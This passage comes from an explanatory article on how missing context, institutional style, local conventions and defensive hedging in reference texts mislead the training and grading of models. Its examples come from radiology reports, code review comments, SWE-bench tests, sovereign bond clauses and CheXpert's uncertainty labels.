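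Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't remove the habit. Their test doesn't fully establish this, because GPT-4 had removed only about 60 per cent of the comparisons and the fine-tuned model was still learning from the rest. The preference method has a clear advantage because it directly lowers the probability of the unwanted sentences, but it also risks adding errors. With the setting that removed the most comparisons, a radiologist or radiology resident found major errors in 85 per cent of 33 reports, up from 64 per cent before the training. With the standard setting, the rate stayed at 64 per cent.

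The team also scored the models against both versions of the references. Against the original reports, the untreated model had a higher RadGraph-F1 than the model with standard preference training (0.2005 versus 0.1937). Against the edited reports, the order reversed (0.1924 versus 0.1932). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the reversal is what one would expect if scoring against the original references rewards invented comparisons.

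### Supplying the earlier scan

The alternative is to keep the comparisons and give the model the scan they refer to. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model for chest X-rays that does this. Besides the current images, the model can receive the previous image, the previous report, and the comparison section of the current report, where the radiologist notes which earlier studies were available. In 2,181 cases with an earlier scan, the team removed these inputs in various combinations and counted how many of the model's reports still mentioned a comparison.

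| Inputs during training | Inputs during the test | Reports mentioning a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study and comparison section | Both | 85.6% |
| Earlier study and comparison section | Comparison section only | 72.9% |
| Earlier study and comparison section | Earlier study only | 71.2% |
| Earlier study and comparison section | Neither | 38.6% |
| Neither | Neither | 75.8% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the hidden-variable account. Both models wrote without information about earlier scans, but the one trained without it mentioned comparisons about twice as often as the one trained with it. Its rate of 75.8 per cent was close to the 75 per cent that Bannur and colleagues give for the archive, though an appendix cites 40 per cent. The radiologists had mentioned comparisons in 91.8 per cent of these cases. Nothing in the model's input showed that all these patients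 had earlier scans, so it mentioned comparisons at roughly the archive's average rate.

The pattern was even clearer for side views of the chest. A model trained without the side view or the section describing how the images were taken still mentioned a side view in 36.1 per cent of its reports, compared with 35.6 per cent of the radiologists' reports. A model trained with this information but then run without it mentioned a side view in only 5.1 per cent.

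Extra context also improved the medical content. The CheXbert F1 was 43.7 with the earlier study and comparison section, and 39.3 for the model that never had them. Some of this benefit may come from a shortcut, because the comparison section indicates that the radiologist is about to describe a change, but not what changed. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the model uses this section to determine whether to mention a change and the earlier image to determine which change to report. A hospital that wants a draft before the radiologist has written anything would need to supply the section some other way.

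Newer systems show the same partial improvement. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, trained one version of a model with context, such as earlier studies and the reason for the examination, and another without it. They tested both without context and searched the output for 33 words and phrases such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". Training with context reduced the share of findings sections containing such a term from 22.9 to 10.7 per cent, and the share of impressions from 43.8 to 25.8 per cent. Some of these terms can describe a single image, so the counts probably include a few legitimate uses.

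Kang and colleagues also found that the context has to be present in both training and use to help much. On their main test of findings, supplying it only in training raised a clinical score by 0.45 points, supplying it only in use raised the score by 0.25, and supplying it at both stages raised the score by 3.24. A hospital can therefore expect little benefit from giving old scans to a model trained without them.

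This evidence supports an objection to deleting comparisons from the archive. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on the edited reports loses the ability to describe real changes, even when it is given an earlier scan to compare. They leave the training data unchanged and adjust the model while it writes. They use pairs of reports with and without historical language to estimate the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to making a comparison. They try to separate this direction from the medical content, then use it to steer the model away from comparisons at each word.

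In Li and colleagues' main test, a classifier's score for references to the past fell from 0.237 to 0.189, while F1 on diagnostic labels rose from 0.224 to 0.321. A user could switch the adjustment off when an earlier scan is available. But the reduction in invented comparisons is modest, and they found a second model with a different design harder to steer.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a product that compares a new X-ray with an earlier one, if available, as soon as a user opens the case. In the report's example, it correctly describes a worsening infection and a growing pleural effusion. The developers acknowledge that subtler changes, such as a fracture that has only just become visible, are harder to catch in a single pass. For these, the system reads each scan separately and then compares the two readings.

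Invented comparisons remained common in research models that lacked earlier scans. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that draws on similar reports from an archive. Physicians checked its output on 22 examinations from outside the training data and found unsupported comparisons in 9 cases, against 20 for the baseline model, though the sample is too small to estimate the difference reliably. In one of the paper's examples from MIMIC-CXR, the radiologist's reference report describes the hilar contours, the outlines where vessels enter the lungs, as stable, and the model's report does the same. A word-matching score counts this as a success, although the model had no earlier image of the patient.

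### Review comments that need more than the diff

Code review has a similar problem. Developers who train models to write review comments usually give the model a *diff* (the lines a programmer added and removed) and use a colleague's comment on it as the reference. The colleague may also have read the rest of the file, the earlier discussion and other parts of the project. If the comment is "We already have a function for this" and the function is in another file, the model can't know that it exists.

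In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) measured how often such pairs occur in CodeReviewer, a widely used dataset with 117,739 training pairs. They drew 383 pairs at random, giving a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Two researchers independently judged whether each comment was useful feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and they resolved their disagreements by discussion. They judged 184 pairs, or 48 per cent, to be misaligned, and sorted them into three groups.

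| Type of misalignment | Pairs | Comments in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic ambiguity | 25 | 20 with an unclear or incomplete meaning; 5 in which the reviewer was unsure whether a problem existed |
| Lack of actionability | 98 | 56 questions that suggested no change; 32 descriptive remarks or acknowledgements; 9 general comments on the proposed change; 1 piece of chit-chat |
| Context dependence | 61 | 44 that nobody could infer from the diff; 14 about other lines in the file; 1 each about another change, an earlier comment and a possibly broken link |

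The hidden-variable account applies most directly to the 61 context-dependent pairs, which are 16 per cent of the sample. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on these pairs learns "to guess a review rather than to infer it from its input". Some of the 20 unclear comments may also have made sense to people who had followed the discussion. The largest group has a different problem. A question such as "Why did you move this?" may be reasonable, but the developer wanted a model that suggests improvements.

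The team then tested whether their taxonomy could help a language model filter out the bad pairs. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini three increasingly detailed prompts, the last of which included the taxonomy. On the team's own sample, when GPT-3.5-turbo read only the comments, it identified suitable pairs with an F1 of 0.65 before they added the taxonomy and 0.63 afterwards. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.41 to 0.55, but random labelling also scored 0.55.

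Adding the diff made the results worse, even though the filter has to decide whether the comment follows from it. With the taxonomy and the diff, GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 fell to 0.57, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 348 of the 383 pairs. Both models were old by 2026, and a current one might do better. The experiment mainly shows that listing categories in the prompt is not enough to make a weak filter reliable.

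### Different counts of unsuitable comments

An earlier inspection produced a lower figure. In *Code Review Automation*, Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024) examined 2,291 predictions, with their inputs and references, from the test sets of three systems. Some systems wrote comments and others revised code in response to them. The team discarded 574 cases, or 25 per cent, because of problems in the data.

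Their breakdown lists 281 unclear comments, 182 that requested no change, 74 that the programmer had ignored when revising the code, 16 attached to the wrong code and 16 with other problems. These add up to 569, five short of the stated total. The unclear comments were often unclear because context was missing. One reference read "ah, ok, that would be clearer", which makes no sense without the preceding message. Another, "Awesome work so far, Eli!", is clear but gives a model nothing to improve.

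Counting only the CodeReviewer cases in which the model had to write a comment gives a closer comparison with the 48 per cent. The listed problems account for 132 of these 412 cases, or 32 per cent. The samples still differ, because Tufano and colleagues looked only at Java code and deliberately included some predictions that closely resembled the reference. They also kept a comment if a person could understand what it referred to, whereas Centellas-Claros and colleagues required that a model could be expected to produce the comment from the diff. The first rule is more lenient, because a person can often understand a remark about another file without being able to come up with it.

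Centellas-Claros and colleagues appear to have mixed up the earlier noise figures. They attribute 38 per cent to Tufano and colleagues and 25 per cent to Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, who had tried to clean the same dataset with language models. But Tufano and colleagues reported 25 per cent, and the 2026 paper's results table lists 98 of the 270 pairs in the sample from Liu's team as noisy, which is 36 per cent.

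### Whether the mismatch is noise

A comment attached to the wrong code is clearly label noise, because it was never a correct response to that code. "Unchanged from the prior study" is harder to classify. It was correct when the radiologist wrote it with both scans available, but became a bad reference when someone building a dataset paired it with only one of them. A review comment that refers to another file has the same problem if the dataset leaves that file out.

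Centellas-Claros and colleagues make this argument about code review. An expert can correct a reference that is wrong, but if the reference depends on information missing from the input, an expert with the full file will confirm that it is right, and the model still won't be able to derive it. The developer then has to change the input, remove the part of the reference that depends on the missing information, or drop the pair. Whether a reference is suitable depends on the input as well as the reference text, so the same report can be a good reference for one model and a bad one for another.

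The argument doesn't cover all 184 misaligned pairs. Some are chit-chat, which more context wouldn't turn into a useful review, so deleting them as noise does little harm to a model meant to suggest changes. Deleting the context-dependent pairs does more harm, because it removes examples of reviewers using knowledge of the wider project. Tufano and colleagues found that the systems they tested were weak in this area. The systems handled simple changes such as renaming a variable fairly well, but tended to fail when the right comment involved moving code or splitting it into separate functions. The team attributes this to input that covers only one function or one fragment of a change.

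### How far more context can help

Both teams recommend giving review models more context, such as the discussion thread, code from other files and the project's conventions. Neither tested whether this produces better comments, so the evidence for it comes mainly from radiology. The taxonomy gives some idea of what missing context a dataset builder could recover. Of the 61 context-dependent comments, 16 refer to other lines in the same file, another change in the same commit or an earlier comment, all of which a project archive normally contains. The group of 44 is harder to assess because the researchers defined it only by what the diff lacks. Some of that information may be elsewhere in the project, and some may have existed only in the reviewer's head.

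Much of a reference can lack support even in a large archive. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (Adams, 2024) compared summaries of hospital stays with the notes from those stays and found that only 41 per cent of the summary sentences passed an automatic test for support.

Models therefore also need a way to respond when information is missing. Centellas-Claros and colleagues propose letting a review model abstain or ask for more context. For this to work in reinforcement learning, the grader has to change too. If it compares every output with the archived comment, a request to see another file scores close to zero, while a plausible guess sometimes earns a reward. Training would teach the model to guess even when it could ask.

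## Institutional style and local conventions

A model can lose marks even when it has every fact it needs about the case, because the reference reflects the habits of the institution that produced it.

Institutional style is a matter of wording and order. For the same normal X-ray, one radiologist may write "Lungs are clear. No pleural effusion" and another "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". A colleague would accept either report, and so would a grader that recognised paraphrases. But a grader that counts shared words gives a model a low score for writing the second when the archive contains the first.

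A local convention is a rule that an outsider could not infer, such as a software project's requirement for one particular sentence in a warning. Recognising paraphrases isn't enough here, because somebody has to decide whether the exact sentence matters. Breaking a convention can also be penalised more heavily than differing in style. A difference in style usually loses only part of a similarity score, whereas a patch that breaks a single tested convention gets a reward of 0.

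Software tests can fairly check some requirements that the task doesn't state. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) rate tests on a four-point scale. Level 1 tests check the behaviour that the task describes. Level 2 tests add details that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error or an existing pattern in the code. Level 3 tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message, and level 4 tests check how the programmer wrote the repair, down to the name of a private function. At levels 3 and 4, some correct repairs by competent programmers from outside the project fail.

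Unlike the hidden facts of the previous section, a standing habit stays the same from case to case. A model trained on one hospital's reports can therefore learn that hospital's habits, and a test on the same hospital's reports won't reveal a problem. If the developer pools reports from several hospitals, the habits become one more hidden variable, and the model has to guess the house style from whatever clues the image contains. One-off choices, such as the name a programmer gives a new function, are worse because a model can't learn them from other cases.

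### Tests that accept only one project's choices

The best-documented examples come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues that developers use to evaluate coding models. Its tests come from the merged change that originally resolved each issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early attempt to remove unfair tests. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers flagged 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject valid repairs, a cautious figure because one reviewer's serious objection was enough to flag a problem. In one problem, from the library scikit-learn, the issue reports that the program ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion that is not shown to the model. OpenAI kept 500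 problems and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

Some unfair tests passed this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The audit found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4 per cent of the 138). The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5 per cent of the 138 and checked functions that the description did not mention in 18.8 per cent, while another 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous flaws.

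One of the flawed problems comes from pylint, a program that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code. A user filed an issue saying that the tool ignored type hints (notes in the code that give a variable's type) and asking for the types to appear in the diagram. The programmers put part of their solution in a new function named get_annotation, and their tests import that function by name, though the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could put the same logic in an existing function, or call its new one read_type_hint, and draw every diagram correctly. Its patch would still fail, because Python would stop with an import error before running any test in the file.

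The audit's example from sympy, a mathematics library, has a different cause. The programmers resolved three issues in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the models covers only one. This is closer to missing context than to style or convention. The function nthroot_mod looks for values of *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder on division by *p*. The described bug is that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. For example, 0 should be among the fifth roots of 17 × 17 modulo 17. A model can repair this with a short check, but the programmers' change also extended the function to moduli that are not prime. Models often made the described repair and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

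The figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. If none of the other 362 problems had a flaw, the overall share would be 16.4 per cent. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge all 500 problems, and flagged 23 per cent for tests at level 3 or 4. After a model loosened the flagged tests, 61 per cent of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of the new tests may have been too lenient, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result. When the model was forced to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, only 29 per cent of previously failed patches passed.

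A model can also pass an unfair test if it has memorized details from the archive. One problem, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named edit_only, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had introduced the parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data, and stopped reporting them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later found many broken tasks there too.

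### The same tests as training rewards

OpenAI audited tests that developers use for evaluation. The audit alone doesn't show that training rewards have the same flaws, but this is a reasonable inference because developers build many training collections in the same way, from issues and merged changes.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from an audit of SWE-Gym, a public training collection. Language models from two companies compared every check in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. When a model flagged a check, the models had to write alternative repairs that followed the issue, and the flag counted only if the tests rejected a repair that its writer considered reasonable.

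Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55 per cent) had a test that rejected a reasonable repair. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue had not requested, as in the sympy example. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. Language models decided what was reasonable, so two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. Both found that 33 of 45 flagged checks required something that the issue and the code left open. Among 30 unflagged checks, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one.

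The effect on training depends on whether the model sometimes meets the convention. If it never does, every patch in a GRPO group gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. In one task from the data library pandas, the model sometimes met the convention. The issue asks programmers to deprecate a way of passing JSON text to a function but doesn't give the wording of the warning, and the hidden test requires the exact text that the pandas programmers wrote. In one group, all eight patches added a warning. Two reproduced the required text and got a reward of 1. The other six got 0, including four that failed only the wording test. Training on these rewards makes the required text more likely and those four patches less likely.

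Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5 per cent of the groups it could learn from. Models trained on audited tasks did better on new problems than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs of one small model, the gain was 2.4 percentage points on problems from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The hardest audited tasks also offered rewards that the model could earn, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from removing arbitrary requirements.

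### Clauses that lawyers copy

Lawyers usually draft a contract by adapting clauses from an earlier one, called a precedent. This saves time and gives the other side's lawyers wording they recognise, but it can keep a clause in use after its purpose has become unclear.

The best-known example is the pari passu clause in sovereign bonds, which governments issue to borrow money. A typical clause promises that the bonds will rank *pari passu* (Latin for "on equal footing") with the government's other unsecured foreign debt. In a company's bonds, this means that creditors of equal rank receive equal shares of what is left if the company goes bankrupt. But no court can liquidate a country, so it isn't obvious what equal ranking gives the bondholders. Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati (2010), in *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, write that in sovereign lending "no one really knows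 what the pari passu clause means".

The uncertainty became expensive for Peru. In 1996 it agreed to restructure its debt with a number of creditors, but Elliott Associates, a fund that had bought Peruvian debt at a steep discount, stayed out. In 2000 Elliott persuaded a court in Brussels that equal ranking meant equal payment, so Peru couldn't pay the other creditors without also paying Elliott its share, and Peru settled. Most people in the market thought the court had misread the clause, yet issuers kept using the old wording in new bonds.

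To find out why, Gulati and Scott interviewed more than 200 sovereign debt lawyers. According to a Jotwell review of their book, *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, most of them had no coherent and consistent explanation of the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. The most senior lawyers tended to tell stories about its history. In one, the clause originally stopped governments from reserving revenue, such as customs duties, for favoured creditors. In another, lawyers had accidentally copied it from corporate bonds.

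Much the same happened after 2011, when New York courts interpreted the version of the pari passu clause in Argentina's bonds. Credit Slips' *Argentina’s (not so) unusual pari passu clause* (2012) found functionally identical language in nearly half of the bonds issued in the 2000s. *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi and colleagues, 2017) reports that meaningful revisions began to appear only in late 2014, by which time governments had issued trillions of dollars in bonds with the uncorrected wording.

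Weidemaier and colleagues compared the lawyers' stories with contracts spanning almost 200 years and found that lawyers had often tailored the language to the deal, so blind copying doesn't fully explain the wording.

If a developer used these bonds as references, a similarity grader would give a lower score to a draft that stated plainly whether equal ranking required equal payment than to one that repeated the old wording. Thousands of matching clauses would also look like strong evidence for the old wording, although many of the lawyers had started from one another's contracts.

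### Corrections to a generated clause

Precedents make good references if lawyers prefer them because they are better drafted, but a model gains less from copying them if lawyers prefer them mainly because they are familiar. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) offers a little evidence on which is true. The paper presents a dataset for testing how well search systems find precedent clauses, with 114 requests such as "termination for convenience". Two experienced lawyers and a student rated the candidate clauses for each request from one to five stars.

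These ratings compare precedents with one another. The paper compares precedents with generated text in only one example. It shows a generated clause that limits a seller's liability, with a lawyer's corrections, beside two highly rated precedents. Two of the corrections address real defects. The clause opens by overriding every other provision in the contract, including its own list of exceptions. It also ties the limit to the amount the buyer has paid, so a buyer who still owed part of the price could recover less.

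Other comments are more about familiarity. The lawyer says that putting the exceptions in a separate subsection "is not wrong", but that they often appear in the same sentence as the limit. Another comment says the generated clause's last paragraph is uncommon in commercial contracts and has an unclear purpose. The objection about purpose is fair, but it also applies to the pari passu clause.

A single example can't show how often lawyers prefer precedents, or why. A better test would hide where each clause came from and ask lawyers to separate changes in legal effect from changes in form. The answers would still vary, since raters in Wang and colleagues' study disagreed significantly in 21 per cent of cases.

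*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) provides more evidence that generated clauses can be poor. A panel of three language models judged about 59 per cent of nearly 9,000 clauses from four small models to be ambiguous, risky or potentially unenforceable. One limit on liability, for example, had no exception for fraud or breaches of confidentiality. But this study also mixes quality with familiarity. One of its nine criteria is whether the text follows standard drafting conventions, and a clause's overall rating is its worst score on any criterion, so a sound clause could be rated risky just because its form is unusual. Lawyers' preference for precedents therefore has some basis in quality, but neither study shows how much of it comes from familiarity.

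### Differences between hospitals' reports

Reports of the same findings can differ in much more than vocabulary. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a radiologist to sort the differences into four groups.

| Difference | One report | Another report |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Headings for each part of the body | Continuous prose |
| Completeness | Every normal and abnormal finding | Only the main abnormalities |
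| Level of detail | "Cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55" | "Mild cardiomegaly" |
| Language | "Cardiomegaly" | "Enlarged cardiac silhouette" |

A language model then rewrote references from four public archives, making one kind of change at a time. Radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found differences that could change a patient's treatment in only 1.2 per cent. The images and the tested models' outputs stayed the same, so almost any change in score had to come from how the reference was written.

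In one case, the model CheXagent correctly reported normal findings but missed a granuloma, a small and often harmless nodule. Its GREEN score was 0.833 when the reference listed the normal findings separately, which is the score that five matches and one significant error would give. The score fell to 0 when a clinically equivalent reference summarised those findings in a phrase.

The choice of reference can also change which model appears better. With the original MIMIC-CXR references, a model called Libra scored higher on RadCliQ than one called CheXOne. With 12 kinds of rewritten reference, Libra did significantly worse in six cases, tied in four and did better in two. This is partly because models also differ in their usual wording. On another archive, one kind of rewrite merged separate mentions of the heart and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, into "cardiomediastinal".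 The score rose for a model that already used this word in 59.6 per cent of its reports and fell for one that used it in 0.7 per cent. Rankings based on CheXbert's disease labels were among the most stable, which supports grading extracted facts when a developer wants to ignore style.

These rewrites imitate differences in reporting practice. Studies of actual hospitals also find that models score lower on data from hospitals they weren't trained on, but the causes are harder to separate. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) tested three public models on 1,300 examinations from providers in eight US states, and their scores for the impression section fell by 13 to 18 points. *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) describes a model whose score fell by 9 per cent, from 0.384 to 0.351, on patients from an independent group of hospitals. Its developers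 suspect that differences in the format of earlier reports affected the results, but they didn't test this.

A model may score lower at another hospital because the house style differs, even if it reads the images just as accurately. The patients and scanners may also differ. All 1,300 examinations in the US test, for example, contained at least one confirmed abnormality, which makes them unlike an ordinary day's X-rays. To isolate the effect of style, researchers could rewrite the second hospital's reference reports in the first hospital's style and measure how much of the lost score returns.

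### When to keep a convention

People inside an institution may want conventions that look arbitrary to outsiders. A doctor who has just inserted a chest tube may want the report to say "no pneumothorax" explicitly, because a general statement that the lungs look normal doesn't show that the radiologist looked for a collapsed lung. Jeong and colleagues accept that following local conventions can be part of a report's quality, and recommend that hospitals considering a model first test it against references in their own style.

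Copied contract terms can carry meaning too. West (2024) points out that even bad boilerplate began with a lawyer who saw a problem and wrote a clause to address it. Drawing on interviews about corporate loans, Buccola and Hoffman argue in *Precedent Terms* that negotiators use past deals to decide what is reasonable, and that a party who wants something very different has to justify it. A model that rewrote a familiar term for clarity could reopen a point that both sides considered settled. This argument for keeping familiar terms is stronger for those that lawyers understand and negotiate than for clauses whose meaning they can't explain.

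Zhang and colleagues call a software test that checks for a project's exact wording "a fair regression test but a wrong reward label". The project may want to prevent accidental changes to a message, but a model can't be expected to guess the message's exact wording.

A convention should become an instruction when somebody depends on it and the user can state it. One task in SWE-Gym comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their software. The issue specifies the type of error, but the test also requires an exact message. Programs that rely on moto might check that message, which is a good reason to keep the requirement. When Zhang and colleagues added one sentence giving the message, the model solved the task in seven of eight attempts, up from none.

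The same approach works for reports. *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation* (2025) describes prompts for writing liver MRI reports, which scored lower when researchers used the prompts at a second hospital. The researchers improved the results without retraining by revising the terminology and supplying 25 of that hospital's own reports as examples. *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports* (2025) lets the user choose between concise and more elaborate impressions.

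Instructions can give away too much, however. For one task in the data tool DVC, the test calls a function that the issue doesn't mention. Naming the function makes the test fair, but also reveals where the repair belongs. Only 184 of Zhang and colleagues' 588 attempts to repair a task passed all their checks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes another project that repairs underspecified issues, with an agent that may rewrite only the issue text. A separate process handles tests that are too loose.

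A developer should remove a convention from the reference when nobody depends on it. The pandas test could accept any clear deprecation warning, and the pylint test could check the diagram without importing get_annotation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using models to check that training tests "permit equivalent correct implementations". A looser test might also accept wrong repairs, so the developer has to try it on some of those too.

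Comments that express only personal taste are also good candidates for removal. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reviewer with almost no history in the project commented only that a dot would look better than a semicolon in some messages. If that comment is the reference, a model that finds a real bug in the same code scores close to zero on text similarity. Rewriting the comment in a common style wouldn't help, because the problem is what the reviewer chose to mention.

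If a prompt includes a hospital's house style as an instruction, the training data also need examples with different style instructions, and the grader must check whether each report follows its instruction. A model trained only on one hospital's reports can get a perfect score while ignoring the instruction, because the style never changes.

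## Defensive wording and text written for insurers, courts and colleagues

Many professionals write partly for a second reader, such as an insurer or a lawyer, and that text becomes part of the reference standard too.

Here are some invented examples. A radiologist who sees clear lungs adds "pneumonia cannot be excluded" in case a missed infection leads to a lawsuit. The archived text doesn't show whether anything on the image looked suspicious. A clinician treating a sore throat leaves a template's full normal examination in the note, because payment for a visit can depend on what the note documents. Nobody can tell from the note which parts of the body the clinician examined. A code reviewer who knows that a function will crash on an empty list asks, "Should we handle the empty case?" The programmer may recognise this as a demand, but the archive doesn't show whether the reviewer would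 have blocked the change.

In contracts, defensive wording can also change who bears a loss. A seller's lawyer might write that, "to the seller's knowledge", nobody is suing the company. The reader can't tell how hard anyone looked, and the buyer may have to bear the loss if an unknown lawsuit turns up. A model that learned the phrase as standard wording could put it into a draft for a buyer, against the buyer's interests.

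Besides protecting themselves, radiologists hedge because they doubt the diagnosis or want to soften the impact of a finding, according to *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024). In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) cites evidence that defensive hedging doesn't shield radiologists from liability. McCoubrie also distinguishes hedging, which avoids commitment, from appropriate expressions of uncertainty. Radiologists can use the same words for both, which is a problem for developers.

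### How often radiologists hedge

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, searched 276,778 reports from MIMIC-CXR for 35 hedging terms and found 155,542 uses, or 0.56 per report. "Likely", "may" and "appears" accounted for almost half. The count is only a rough measure of doubt, since a radiologist who writes "the heart appears normal" may be sure that it is.

The rate of hedging varies widely between conditions. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used 1,473 MIMIC-CXR reports with each finding labelled definitive or tentative. About 15 per cent of all findings were tentative, but the share was 48.7 per cent for pneumonia and 1.2 per cent for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Missing a collapsed lung is dangerous, so if radiologists hedged mainly to protect themselves, they would probably hedge more about it. The low rate suggests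 that much of the hedging reflects how hard a condition is to identify from an X-ray.

Radiologists also hedge when they report that something is absent. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* (2024) counted uncertain terms in lumbar spine reports and found 221 uses of wording such as "not shown" or "identified" and 96 of wording such as "no obvious", but only 15 of "may be".

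Some hedging is habit. Zafar and colleagues counted 82 phrases expressing a degree of certainty in 40 CT and MRI reports at a hospital in Karachi, or about two per report. After a teaching session on wording, the rate fell to about one per report, with 47 phrases in 50 reports. The samples were small and covered different cases. The team also didn't check the reports against patients' eventual diagnoses, so some of the phrases the radiologists dropped may have been useful warnings.

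### How readers interpret a hedge

Many radiologists and primary care providers in one survey appear to have taken "cannot exclude metastatic disease" to mean that cancer was unlikely to have spread. Diagnostic Imaging's *How is terminology between radiologists and primary care providers interpreted?* reports their answer as a 0 per cent chance, but the lowest answer in the survey was 0 to 25 per cent. Patients in another survey covered by Diagnostic Imaging gave the phrase an average of 2.23 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant 26 to 50 per cent. They also rated "probably represents cancer" higher than "represents cancer" (4.16 against 3.51), the reverse of what a radiologist would intend.

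The average interpretations of radiologists and referring physicians are closer than those of individual doctors. *Communication in radiology*, a study at a cancer centre, found wide variation in how people ranked terms for certainty, but radiologists gave "suggestive of" an average of 7.8 and referring physicians gave it 7.59. A developer could therefore estimate what a phrase usually means and still be wrong about what a particular radiologist meant by it.

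Wording can change a patient's care. Zafar and colleagues cite a survey in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75 per cent after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2 per cent after "benign cyst".

### How a hedge becomes a label

A developer training a classifier has to turn these phrases into numbers. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for later work. The researchers collected 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital and wrote a program that reads each report and marks 14 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. CheXbert, the classifier described earlier, uses the same observations.

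The program checks for "cannot exclude" before "exclude", so it marks "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain rather than negative. It also marks "heart size is stable" as uncertain, although the radiologist may have had no doubt. It treats "no evidence of" as a plain negative, so the label doesn't preserve the softer wording.

The training set had 15,658 uncertain labels for pneumonia and only 4,576 positive ones, so it mattered how the uncertain labels were handled. Irvin and colleagues compared several approaches, including ignoring them, counting them as negative, and counting them as positive.

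Suppose a report contains the sentence "Findings may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", wording that Irvin and colleagues describe as very common. Atelectasis is a collapsed area of lung, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or other material. The program marks both as uncertain. Suppose the model gives atelectasis a probability of 0.7 and consolidation 0.2. Training reduces a loss, which is −ln *p* for a positive label and −ln(1 − *p*) for a negative one, where *p* is the model's probability for that finding.

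| Policy | Loss for atelectasis | Loss for consolidation | Effect of this sentence on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | None |
| Count as negative | 1.20 | 0.22 | Lowers both probabilities |
| Count as positive | 0.36 | 1.61 | Raises both probabilities |

The radiologist probably meant that one of the two conditions was present, and none of these policies can represent that.

Irvin and colleagues measured accuracy on 200 examinations that three radiologists had labelled from the images. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. For atelectasis, AUC was 0.858 when hedges counted as positive, 0.818 when they were ignored and 0.811 when they counted as negative. For consolidation, counting hedges as positive gave the lowest AUC, 0.899, against 0.938 for ignoring them and 0.932 for counting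 them as negative.

The differences for consolidation were not statistically significant, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. When radiologists reviewed images from "atelectasis versus consolidation" cases, they often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not, so the same hedged wording usually accompanied atelectasis but not consolidation.

### Hedges in newer work

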